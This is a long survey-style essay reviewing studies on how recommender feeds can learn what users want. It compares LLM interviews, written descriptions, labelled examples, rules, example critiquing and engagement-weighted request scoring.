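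An older experiment did not use the scoring guide. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had 388 people either write a paragraph about their preferences, answer questions from GPT-4, or label examples. The interactive versions lasted up to five minutes. One of the three tasks was about which online articles people would like to read. The other two were about which email addresses a website should accept and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Participants then judged new items, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from the paragraph or the raw transcript of the conversation. If the model gave a 70% chance that someone would want to read an article and the person did want to, it scored 0.7.

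The transcripts led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten settings, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraphs in every setting. The groups were small, with 20 to 30 people for each combination of task and method, and not all the differences were statistically significant. Unlike the later study, this one had the model read an ordinary conversation without rating levels, and it didn't make participants choose between two feeds. The advantage of asking questions therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on rating levels or on that choice.

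Written preferences can also mislead. In the email task, GPT-4 did slightly worse with people's paragraphs than with no information about those people, though the difference may have been noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

### Effort and borrowed words

Participants might have favoured the interview feed because they had put more effort into it. Showing the feeds in random order does little to prevent this, as Popowski and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who has just spent several minutes discussing the Buffalo Bills can probably tell which feed came from that conversation.

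The guided group also did extra work, which helps control for this bias. On a standard workload questionnaire, the two groups reported about the same mental demand and effort, but interviewed participants rated their success at the task higher, at 17.1 on a scale from 0 to 20, against 15.1 for the guided group. They also reported slightly less frustration and time pressure, even though the interview took longer and some complained about waiting for the LLM to reply. They answered these questions while the system was still preparing the feeds, so they may have begun the comparison expecting the new feed to be good.

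Expectation can't fully explain the results, because 29% of interviewed participants preferred the baseline. Interviewed participants were also more likely than guided ones to have strong preferences in either direction. If they had just been loyal to the feed they had worked on, fewer of them should have strongly preferred the baseline.

Some answers may also not reflect participants' own preferences, because the interviewer offers examples with most of its questions and participants often echoed them or even copied and pasted them. A participant who did this may have recognised a forgotten preference, as Bond and colleagues' students recognised objectives on a master list, or may have had no view and picked the nearest acceptable phrase. The importance rating should help to separate the two cases, but someone who copies an answer without much thought might also rate it carelessly.

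Popowski and colleagues accept that suggestions help shape preferences, and note that people sometimes answer questions they don't feel strongly about. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users mark an answer as tentative. They don't report how many preferences in the scoring guides began as the LLM's suggestions, or whether participants valued those as much as the ones they thought of themselves. Both could be worked out from the transcripts and importance ratings.

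### Harder to please after an interview

Interviewed participants rated the posts in their baseline feeds lower than the guided group rated theirs. This is odd because everyone wrote the baseline description before the random assignment, so the two groups' baseline feeds should have been equally good on average. Something after the assignment must have made the interviewed group stricter.

The difference is large enough to change how we read the main result. Popowski and colleagues fitted a statistical model that puts all the post ratings on one log-odds scale. If the interviewed group's baseline posts are at 0, their interview posts are at 0.25. The guided group's posts are at 0.31 at baseline and 0.37 after guidance. A difference of 0.25 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.28. So interviewed people judged their new feed better than their own baseline, but they liked its posts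 only about as much as the guided group liked the posts from their unaided descriptions.

The researchers suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted and so raised their standards. If so, some baseline feeds lost because people judged them by standards they weren't applying when they wrote their descriptions. Someone who has just told an interviewer that they value concise posts will notice long ones that they might otherwise have read happily.

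Another explanation is the side-by-side display. Posts may look worse next to better ones, and the interviewed group was more likely to have a better feed on the other side of the screen. In that case, their standards may not have changed.

Li and colleagues checked whether answering a model's questions had shifted people's preferences. For each test item, they compared the share of people who said yes after being questioned with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no sign of a shift. Their participants judged items without a rival feed beside them, which fits the idea that contrast caused the result in the feed study. But the shares could stay the same if individuals moved in opposite directions, and questions about stealing bread may affect people differently from questions about their own feeds. It would help to ask people who had been interviewed and people who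 had not to rate the same ordinary posts, with no second feed on the screen.

### When people preferred their own description

Many of the 29% who chose the baseline feed found the interview feed too narrow. One called it "extremely repetitive", and others described the baseline as broader or more balanced. The interviewer's focus on single posts probably contributed to the narrowness.

Others found irrelevant posts in their interview feed. One participant had asked for *Star Wars* in both versions, but the baseline feed contained more of it, and some posts in the interview feed seemed unrelated. This was partly because the inventory had few posts on the main topic. Once the system had used them up, it filled the feed with posts that matched minor wishes. Popowski and colleagues expect a larger pool of posts to help interview feeds most, because those feeds are the most specific. If so, the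 experiment may understate how much an interview can help.

The appendix on the earlier study explains these failures better. Eight participants complained of irrelevant posts in the interview feed. For four of them, the system had rated those posts much lower than the ones in the baseline feed, which suggests that it had run out of good matches. For two more, the ratings were slightly lower. For the remaining two, the system had evidently rated the posts as suitable, but the participants disagreed.

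One participant in that study had asked for "more positive posts to enjoy my life", perhaps about new places and interesting ideas. The interview led to a 170-word text about fashion, including the inner workings of high-fashion workshops. The participant preferred the baseline feed because more of its posts were positive. Another participant cared most about personal announcements such as weddings, to which the interview feed gave too little weight.

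The researchers conclude from such cases that a short description sets priorities by leaving everything else out. If someone writes one sentence about positive posts, a model has little except positivity to base its selection on. After six more answers about fabrics and designers, positivity is one wish among many. The longer text can therefore represent the participant less well than the shorter one, even though they may have meant every answer.

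People who began with a specific description also tended to prefer the baseline, though Popowski and colleagues call this association noisy. One such description named three areas of science and several comedians. Someone who asks only for "music, art, food, and nature" has more to gain from questions. Participants who preferred the interview feed were often good at saying when they had no preference, which kept minor details out of the final text.

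To address this problem, the main study added importance ratings and instructions to suggest broader options when a request became too narrow. The lead over the baseline grew from 2 points to 19, but the earlier sample was too small to show that these changes were the reason. The soccer case also suggests that the LLM didn't always follow the ratings. Popowski and colleagues still list the handling of priorities among their system's main weaknesses, and people would find it tiresome to explain fully how their wishes rank against each other.

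### Why a paragraph of guidance did so little

The failure of written guidance seems to conflict with the experiments by Bond and colleagues, in which category headings helped people list more objectives. The dissertation study is the closest match because its students, like the guided group, made a second attempt with prompts. On average, 2.9 of the objectives they later ticked on the master list matched something they had added at the second attempt and nothing from the first. This raised the number they had recalled by over 30%.

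The form of the prompts may explain some of the difference. The students saw a separate heading for each category, with blank lines under it, so they could see what they had not yet considered. The guided group read all their prompts in one paragraph and then had a single text box for their answer. They could write two sentences about topics and feel they had answered the whole paragraph. Motivation probably mattered too, because a dissertation takes years and the feed existed only for a 40-minute study.

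The two experiments also measured different outcomes, as Bond and colleagues counted objectives while Popowski and colleagues asked which feed people liked. Someone could add three sincere preferences to a description and get almost the same 20 posts, either because the model had already inferred them or because no better posts were available. Many guided participants reported that their two feeds shared posts or were hard to tell apart. Popowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to how little people had changed their descriptions, but they don't report how many preferences each description contained, so we can't tell how often people had added preferences that made no difference to their feeds.

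Some guided participants' comments suggest they wanted help with more than remembering. One had to think for some time before finding anything to write. Another was annoyed and afraid of "getting it wrong somehow". They had instructions to consider how they wanted to feel, but nothing that showed them what a useful answer would look like. The interviewer's examples did show this, but they risked supplying the answer.

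### Questions that continue while people browse

Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction once, within minutes of the interview. They warn that specific preferences may be less stable than general ones, in which case a detailed scoring guide could go out of date faster than a vague description. For example, a fan who names four leagues in November may want something else once two of the seasons end.

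Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, spreads its questions out over time. The user enters a brief preference, such as seeing more scientific fun facts, and an LLM expands it into a list of the kinds of videos that would fit. When it is unclear whether a video fits, Compass asks the user whether they want more like it and revises the list accordingly. It also suggests new preferences based on what the user has been watching and gives periodic summaries.

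In a ten-day trial with 15 people, one group used Compass and the other used a version that left them to update their preferences and adjust the feed themselves. People with Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The others averaged 0.14 times because almost nobody did so, and some forgot that the system existed. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use.

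The questions only partly explain the better feeds. Barua and colleagues attribute much of the difference to another feature, which steered YouTube's own recommendations. It ran automatically for the group that was asked questions, while people in the other group rarely triggered it. The trial was also small. Its clearest finding is that people answer short questions that appear while they browse, but almost never go back to revise a description on their own. An interview at the start would probably need to continue in some form as people use the feed.

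### Would a fixed form do as well?

No one seems to have published a replication of the feed interview experiment or tested it against a fixed list of questions. That comparison matters because a form is faster and cheaper than a conversation with an LLM and would avoid the long waits that some participants disliked. Two studies from 2026 compared adaptive interviews with fixed questions for other purposes.

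In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked American homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer questioned 139 of them and followed up on their answers, while 154 others recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same topics. Another 24 spoke to professional interviewers. The AI interviews produced longer and deeper answers than the fixed questions, and covered more themes than either alternative. For the same budget of about $5,000, they also uncovered the most customer needs.

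The researchers then gave an LLM each person's answers from the AI interviews or the fixed questions, and had it predict how that person would respond to real mailers, commercials and marketing claims. Both sets of answers led to better predictions than demographic information alone, but the richer interviews were no better than the fixed questions. A feed has to make the same kind of prediction, using what a person said to predict how they will react to posts they haven't seen.

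Su, Liu and Hu (2026) reached a more discouraging result in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. They had an LLM interview 46 adults for about an hour on broad psychological themes, then used another LLM to predict their answers to 25 moral and social dilemmas. With the full interview, the model was right 40.0% of the time, slightly less often than guessing the most common answer among the other participants (40.7%). For the 26 people who had answered both adaptive and fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive ones and 39.4% with the fixed ones, not a meaningful difference.

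An audit of the transcripts by another LLM suggested why. For 85% of the errors, it found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help the model identify people's personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not the rules people use to make decisions.

A feed interview is easier because it asks about the posts themselves, but the distinction is still useful. "I want to feel informed" resembles a trait and leaves most choices between posts open, while "Northeast Ohio" and "no opinion-only posts" are closer to rules. In the six cases that Popowski and colleagues present in detail, the answer that improved the feed named a league, a place, some topics, a kind of sports post or a tone, rather than a general purpose. The opening stage may still have helped the LLM ask better questions later,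 but the experiment didn't test the stages separately.

A short form might therefore capture much of the benefit. It could have separate boxes for which places, teams or subtopics the person means, whether they want facts, opinions or jokes, what would spoil the feed, and which of these matters most. These questions would have caught the problems with the soccer, the distant weather alerts and the football banter, and separate boxes would be harder to skip than a paragraph of guidance. An interviewer would still do better with unusual requests, where nobody could have written the right question in advance. An interviewer may also make better use of a small number of questions. Su and colleagues cite research in which adaptive questioning did better only when there were few questions to ask, and the feed interviewer aims for six to nine.

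Forms and conversations reveal little about reactions that people don't put into words. Deng and colleagues compared people's explanations with the model's and found that people relied more on quick, intuitive reactions, especially to images and videos, while the model relied more on reasoning. The model predicted a person's ratings better when it also had that person's response to one similar item.

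## Judging examples instead of writing rules

The woman in Ohio may not be able to say what makes a local news story alarmist, but she can probably tell when she sees one. A system could show her a few dozen posts, ask which ones she wants, and infer from her answers which others she would want. Because she only has to recognize what she wants, this approach should pick up preferences she would forget to mention and some she couldn't explain. The software then has to do the hard part, which is finding a general pattern in a small number of answers.

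### Choosing, labelling and updating

Systems that learn from examples usually choose a batch of posts, have the person label each one (for instance as "keep" or "remove"), and update a model of what the person wants before choosing the next batch.

Labeling random posts wastes much of the person's effort, because the software could already have guessed many of the answers. A common alternative is uncertainty sampling, in which the software asks about the posts for which the person's answer is hardest to predict. Suppose that after ten labels, the model estimates a 0.94 chance that the woman in Ohio wants a notice about a school concert, a 0.05 chance that she wants a celebrity story and a 0.51 chance that she wants a report of a burst water main. The software asks about the water main. If she keeps that report, the model raises its estimates for similar posts, such as ones about road closures.

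At best, each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. If her taste had to match one of 1,000 possible rules, ten perfectly chosen questions could identify it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. There are far more than 1,000 possible tastes, and no collection of posts splits them in half every time. A typed sentence like "no car crashes" can rule out many possible tastes at once.

All three steps can go wrong. The software can only show her posts it has, and if one post in 50 is of the kind she objects to, a random hundred will contain about two. Uncertainty sampling doesn't fully solve this, because it tends to skip posts that the model misclassifies with high confidence. People also get tired, and their criteria can shift as they label.

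The deeper problem is that judging a post doesn't record the reason for the judgment. Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, asked 24 people to think aloud about posts in their own feeds on Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok or Twitter. Participants named a feature of the post and explained why it mattered to them, such as a hashtag that belonged to a fashion trend they were following. Someone else might value the same post for its author, but both people would give it the same "keep" label. Feng and colleagues therefore favour letting people teach the software as they would a student, by choosing examples, explaining what matters in them and correcting the results.

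### Labels, rules and prompts on the same task

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared labelling examples with two ways of putting preferences into words. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral and drawn many comments. Each participant built three filters for unwanted comments, one with each method, in random order and with 15 minutes for each.

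In the labelling system, participants marked real comments as "keep" or "remove", and the system used uncertainty sampling to choose the next batch. The rule system removed comments containing chosen words or phrases, allowed exceptions and suggested synonyms. In the prompt system, participants described the comments they didn't want, with examples if they liked, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 applied the description.

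Before building anything, each participant had labelled 100 other comments, which the researchers used to test all three filters. They reported four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all 100 comments on which the filter agreed with the person.
- Precision is the share of the removed comments that the person wanted removed.
- Recall is the share of the unwanted comments that the filter removed.
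- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

The table gives the average differences between the systems, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

| Measure | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules | Rules compared with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
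| Precision | +7.4 | −2.3 | +9.7* |
| Recall | +20.5* | +23.2* | −2.7 |
| F1 | +14.1* | +10.5* | +3.6 |
| F1 after 5 minutes | +15.9* | +15.5* | +0.5 |

Prompts caught many more of the unwanted comments, yet accuracy hardly differed. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments. Suppose one filter removes 20 comments and another removes 40, and half of each filter's removals are comments the person wanted removed. Recall doubles from 29% to 57%, but both filters classify 65 comments correctly, as would a filter that removed nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues give more weight to F1 than to accuracy.

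Prompts were also faster. They reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and participants had to read only 53 comments, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules. But the prompts hardly improved after that. The other two systems started lower and were still improving when time ran out.

High recall matters a great deal to someone who wants to block abuse. It matters less for a feed with 20 places and hundreds of suitable posts, because the feed can miss most of them as long as the ones it shows are good. Precision is closer to what such a feed needs, and the final difference in precision between prompts and labels could be due to chance.

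The experiment also changed both the input and the model. It used each person's labels to train a simple statistical model from scratch, but gave the prompts to GPT-4, which had already learned from huge amounts of text what an insult looks like. GPT-4 did not receive the labels. The results therefore show that a short description and a large model did better than about 130 judged comments and a small model, but not whether the description or the judgments contained more information about what the person wanted.

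Participants had no clear favourite among the three systems. They found labelling easiest when they could sense what they disliked but not define it, and rated it less frustrating and less mentally demanding than writing prompts or rules. One participant trusted the software to spot trends more than "me looking at everything and trying to build my own". Participants found prompts easiest for clear, general preferences, and rules easiest for particular events, such as a bombing someone no longer wanted to hear about.

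People who already knew what they wanted found labelling irritating, because they had to make dozens of small decisions to express what they could have said in a sentence. One wanted to ban calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another worried that if all the comments they removed happened to mention Texas, the software would learn to remove comments about Texas.

Participants who wrote prompts had trouble when they tried to make finer distinctions. One wanted to remove harsh personal attacks and keep minor ones, such as calling someone a fool, but couldn't get GPT-4 to separate the two. Many participants resorted to pasting in comments that the filter had misjudged, in effect labelling them, but GPT-4 sometimes failed to remove even those comments.

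### How much a few verdicts reveal

An older experiment suggests that rating a dozen items reveals fairly little about what a person likes. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, randomly assigned 518 people to one of four short questionnaires, then used the answers to predict which of 24 articles and images each person would bookmark. Rating 12 sample items took a median of 55 seconds and gave predictions with an F1 score of 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Choosing favourite topics took 16 seconds and gave the same score. A checklist of reasons for liking things, such as qualities people enjoy and goals they have, took 38 seconds and did best, at 0.34, while a personality test did worst.

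Ratings were more useful for images, where they scored 0.34 and topics 0.30, than for articles, where they scored 0.27 and topics 0.29. This fits earlier interviews by Schnabel and colleagues, in which people explained their choices through feelings and associations, such as "this is beautiful", for 77% of images but only 32% of articles. Ratings may be most useful when people find it hardest to state their reasons. However, the software learned from only about 100 people per questionnaire, and it might have made better use of the ratings with more data.

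### Using labels to write the description

An LLM can turn a person's labels into a description, so people no longer have to choose between labelling examples and writing descriptions. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) built a system that does this. The user writes a rough description and labels 20 comments. The LLM classifies each available comment five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and the system favours those with inconsistent classifications when choosing which 20 to label. The system then groups the LLM's mistakes by their apparent cause, drafts changes to the description, tests them against the labels and offers the best ones to the user. The user can edit all of the finished text, which has a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone.

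Sixteen students each built a filter for either political hate speech or rich accounts of food culture, both of which the researchers had deliberately defined vaguely. The students then had three rounds to improve it by pointing out a mistake, reviewing a common type of error or editing the description. On 100 comments that each student had labelled, average accuracy rose from 57% to 64%, and F1 from 0.710 to 0.756. (The F1 figures look too high, because F1 can't exceed the midpoint between precision and recall, and the published averages put that midpoint at 0.61 before the corrections and 0.66 after them.)

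A fully automatic method that rewrote the description from the labels reached an F1 of 0.749, practically the same. Yet all 16 students preferred to make the corrections themselves, even though they found it fairly demanding. They liked choosing which mistakes mattered, and one changed some earlier labels after deciding they were wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effort may have biased the students in favour of their own filters. Both methods used labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels added to the original description. Even after the corrections, the students disagreed with their filters' decisions on more than a third of the comments.

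The researchers also gave a version of the system to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. All ten built filters for their own comments, and six kept using the tool or said they would like to. Creators who deal with many comments have a stronger reason to build filters than most people scrolling a feed. No one seems to have repeated the comparison of labels, rules and prompts with a current LLM that receives all three.

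### What people know about a single film

Learning from examples assumes that a person's verdict on one item helps predict their verdict on the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *You Know What You Will Like* that some of what people know about their own taste doesn't carry over so easily. They used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage asked members to predict their ratings of films they hadn't seen, from half a star to five stars. The researchers compared these predictions with the ratings members entered a median of 58 days later.

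The forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Three recommenders that the researchers built from up to 33 million ratings, and updated with all the member's ratings so far, reached 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. For comparison, when members rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86. Adding the member's forecast to the recommenders' data reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 26%.

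Chen and colleagues explain the result by splitting a rating into four parts:

rating = general appeal of the film + generosity of the member + match between the two + noise

Ratings from many people give a recommender a good estimate of the first two parts, but it can learn about the match only from the member's past ratings. The member may also know that the trailer didn't appeal to them, or that they love the director's earlier films but never rated them. When the researchers subtracted a prediction based only on the film's and the member's averages, the forecasts correlated at 0.63 with the remainder of the rating, compared with at most 0.47 for the recommenders.

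The site could try to learn such things once and reuse them. For example, if a member regularly expects to enjoy action films more than the recommender predicts, the software could raise its predictions for all action films, which amounts to a rule about that member. The researchers tested this by summarising each member's earlier forecasts about other films, giving more weight to similar films. The summaries didn't measurably improve the predictions, but the member's forecast for the specific film still did.

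This suggests that people know things about particular cases that neither they nor the software can easily turn into rules. If so, even a careful description would leave out some of that knowledge. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody asked the members to write rules. A sentence like "I'll watch anything by this director" might have supplied the missing information. The software also typically had only 11 earlier forecasts to work with.

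The recommenders predicted members' later ratings better than averages did, largely by learning from how each member had rated other films. Predictions from the film's and the member's averages alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the later ratings. The recommenders also nearly matched the members' own forecasts at putting two of a member's films in the right order, which is closer to what a feed does. The forecasts got 72% of pairs right and the three recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The site's own predictions got 56% right, and guessing would get 50%. On older, widely rated films that members had once rated but now reported as unseen, the recommenders did as well as the forecasts or better.

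Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts and gave 26,020 forecasts. Only 551 of these, from 277 members, met the researchers' conditions, chiefly that the member rated the film at least a day later. People mostly watch what they expect to like, so members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. The forecasts' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this selection. But the members were film enthusiasts who had chosen to answer, and other people may know less about what they will enjoy.

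Predicting someone's reaction is also more useful for a film than for a post. The prediction can save them from spending two hours on a film they won't like, whereas someone who has judged a post has usually read it. A feed can't ask about every candidate post, so it depends on the part of each judgment that also applies to other posts.

### Examples that bring rules to mind

A well-chosen example can also help people state rules by reminding them of something they forgot to ask for. In example critiquing, the software shows some options, the person says what is wrong with them, and the software adds each criticism to a list of preferences. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) studied which options best prompt such criticisms, using a tool for finding student housing in Switzerland.

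They give the example of a student who asks only for low rent. She would also like somewhere unfurnished and within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so. If the tool shows only the best matches, she will see cheap furnished rooms and may never realise what else is available. So the tool also suggests homes that aren't the best match for her stated wishes but might be if she had one more wish.

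One of these is an unfurnished studio, five minutes from the university, at 600 francs a month. Two furnished rooms are cheaper. For each feature she hasn't mentioned, the tool estimates the chance that a preference about it would put the studio ahead of both rooms. The estimates are 0.5 for furnishing, 0.5 for the type of housing and 0.2 for distance. The tool also assumes a 50% chance that she has a preference about each feature, which halves these figures to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. The chance that at least one hidden preference favours the studio is therefore

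1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.49

This is the highest score among the seven homes in the example, and the studio is also the one that suits her best.

If the tool had asked her directly whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said "apartment" only because she assumed apartments were more likely to be unfurnished. The tool would then have steered her away from the studio. An LLM that interviews people about their feeds could be misled in the same way.

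Viappiani and colleagues tested the suggestions with 63 people who used the tool online in the winter of 2004–05. Some saw six best matches, and others saw three best matches and three suggestions. Over about the same number of rounds, people who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't.

In a second study, 40 students used both versions and then looked through all 100 homes to decide which they liked best. Among those who started without suggestions, 45% had picked that home at first, and 80% picked it with suggestions. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because in the group that used the versions in the opposite order, the share fell from 72% with suggestions to 67% without. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, 45% and 72%, but each group had only about 20 people, so that difference could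 still be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't confirm that suggestions worked by leading people to state more preferences, as the test was not significant (p = 0.14).

In the experiment by Bond and colleagues, by contrast, seeing sample objectives made students miss more of their own, perhaps because the samples were so alike. The housing tool searched for homes that stood out in ways the person hadn't mentioned.

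A similar tool for feeds could show the woman in Ohio two reports of the same storm, one calm and one alarmed, to make her notice the tone. Housing is easier because every home in the database has the same ten features. With a feed, an LLM would first have to work out which features of a post might matter to her.

### Different controls for different jobs

*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied what people do when they can judge posts, write rules and describe what they want in the same place. The system, also called Pilot, is for building Bluesky feeds. Seven people tried an early version, which had keyword and author filters, plus adjustable weights that moved matching posts up or down. They used filters for things they were certain about and weights for milder preferences. They often added a filter to exclude something right after seeing a post that annoyed them.

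Ten people, two of whom had also tried the early version, then compared three versions of an expanded system. The simplest had buttons on each post to ask for more or fewer posts like it. The second added filters, requests in plain words and a list of stored preferences that people could edit. The third also had weights, explanations and topic labels on each post that people could tap. All three used the same ranking method.

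The buttons recorded participants' reactions but not their reasons, and the system inferred the wrong reason for seven of the ten participants. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Another objected to a news outlet rather than the topics it covered. The topic labels solved part of this problem. When a post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, a participant could ask for more of one and less of the other.

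Written rules failed in a different way when the system turned them into keyword filters. One participant asked for academic papers and got a filter for the word "academic", which few papers contain. The third version let people choose to match posts by meaning instead, and one participant's feed filled up again after a keyword filter had emptied it.

When participants had every control, they used each one for a different purpose. Six set the general direction with the broader controls, then refined the feed with the buttons as they read. Three used filters only for things they never wanted to see. Nine of the ten still used the buttons in this fullest version, while only four typed a request. Four people found a simpler version more demanding, mostly because they had trouble correcting their actions or telling whether they had worked. But five said the controls interfered with reading in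 the fullest version, compared with one in the simplest.

The sessions lasted about 75 minutes, and most participants worked or studied in science or technology, so their habits may not be typical. Goyal and colleagues studied what people could express and correct, but not whether their feeds improved.

Each quick reaction with a button can store a preference that is too broad, out of date or wrong, and someone has to correct it later. The researchers call this preference debt. One participant expected to mess up their feed this way and go back every couple of days to fix it. Another wouldn't add any preferences until they had corrected the ones the system had already inferred.

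## Using behaviour to complete and correct a description

Feed software usually has a long record of what a person has watched, liked and skipped, and could use it to guess what their description leaves out. If someone asks for history films and has always given high ratings to slow ones with subtitles, the software can start with those, even though the request didn't mention pace or language. This takes no extra effort from the user, but the software may fill the gaps with the habits the user wrote the description to escape.

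### Adding a request to an engagement score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a simple way to combine written requests with behaviour. They keep the weighted sum of predictions that platforms already use for ranking and add one term:

score = base(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here u is the user, i is an item such as a film or a post, and r is the text of the request. The base score, base(u, i), is the platform's existing score, made up mostly of predictions about what the user will do. The request fit, v(u, i, r), estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request. The weight w sets how much the request counts.

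Suppose someone who often watches celebrity clips asks for serious history. A celebrity clip has a base score of 0.8 and a request fit of 0.1, while a history film has a base score of 0.3 and a fit of 0.9. The film comes first if

0.3 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.1w

which is true when w is greater than 0.625. At w = 0.5 the clip wins by 0.85 to 0.75, and at w = 1 the film wins by 1.2 to 0.9.

Suppose a second history film also has a fit of 0.9, but a base score of 0.5 because the user has liked similar films before. Since the fits are equal, the request adds the same amount to both scores, whatever w is. The second film ranks first only because of the user's past behaviour, which completes the description.

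This helps only if past behaviour reflects the preference that the person left out. The woman in Ohio asks for local news and forgets to ask for a calm tone. A council notice and a local crash video may fit her request equally well. The base score then puts the video first, because she tends to watch crash videos to the end. Raising w doesn't change that order, since the two are tied on the request. To see the notice first, she would have to ask for a calm tone as well.

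### Making the request fit cheap to compute

An LLM could judge how well each item fits a request, but a platform with ten million items would need ten million judgments per request. Carroll and colleagues avoid this through distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one.

They used films from MovieLens. One LLM wrote requests that the site's members might plausibly make, from "need something short" to requests for help with developing a new taste. Another LLM rated how well randomly chosen films matched each request. The researchers used 220,000 of these simulated judgments to train two embedding models. The first, f, turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and the second, g, does the same for a film. Training adjusts both so that

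v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The dot stands for multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a request at (0.5, 0.8) and a film at (0.6, 0.7) would give 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86.

A platform can compute g for every item in advance, so a new request requires only one run of f and some multiplication. For ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this is at least 100 million times more efficient than querying the LLM about each item. This makes it fast enough to use during retrieval, when the system draws up its shortlist. If the request could only reorder the shortlist, it could not add a history film to one that past behaviour had filled with celebrity clips.

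In their experiments, ranking all the films twice, once by each score, and combining the positions worked better than adding the two scores directly. The researchers suspect this was because the two scores were spread so differently. But using positions may reduce the influence of behaviour when the request gives no reason to prefer one film over another. Two films with fits of 0.9000 and 0.9001 are practically tied in the formula, yet they could be hundreds of places apart in a ranking if many films have nearly the same fit. A meaningless difference in fit could then outweigh a clear difference in what the person has liked before.

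### The trial with Letterboxd users

Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. An engagement-based recommender made initial recommendations from each person's ratings. Participants then had eight minutes to find their ideal recommendations using filters for genre and decade, and another eight with the same filters plus written requests. About half did the two sessions in the opposite order, to cancel out practice effects. The table shows the averages, with an asterisk where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

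| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4* |
| Able to express preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2* |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7* |
| Effort needed (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already seen | 15% | 5%* |

People liked writing requests. Some described a "vibe" that didn't belong to any one genre, and others named films and asked for more like them. One participant wrote a detailed request, then decided she didn't want exactly what she had asked for and saw value in "deliberately underspecifying" it. Some omissions are therefore deliberate, and a system that tried to fill every gap would undo them.

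The trial doesn't show how much behaviour contributed, because no version used the requests alone. The weight w is also hard to interpret. Carroll and colleagues set it to 0.995, which in their formula would make the request and the base score count about equally. But they also call the method an interpolation, which normally means the two weights add to 1. In that case, past behaviour had a weight of only 0.005, and participants were using something close to a search engine. The share of films marked "Interested" didn't fall, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest drop, and marking a film is much easier than watching it.

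In a larger simulation, the researchers picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's recommendations resemble the other's. They first found the best combination of filters, then let an LLM write requests as well. The requests closed 30% to 45% of the distance that remained after filtering. However, the LLM could see the target feed and had up to three attempts per starting point. Real users have no target feed to copy, which is much of the reason for the articulation gap.

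Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users choose w. One participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues, who asked for "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me", might have welcomed this. But w only changes the scores of individual items, so it can't reserve a share of the feed for surprises.

### Two selves with different wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a simple model to show why a person's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want, even for a platform that cares only about their happiness. It introduces the model with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

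Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self, system 1, and a deliberate self, system 2. If a post appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next post without thinking. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay or leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences.

Four quantities determine what happens:

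- v̄ is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere in the time one post takes.
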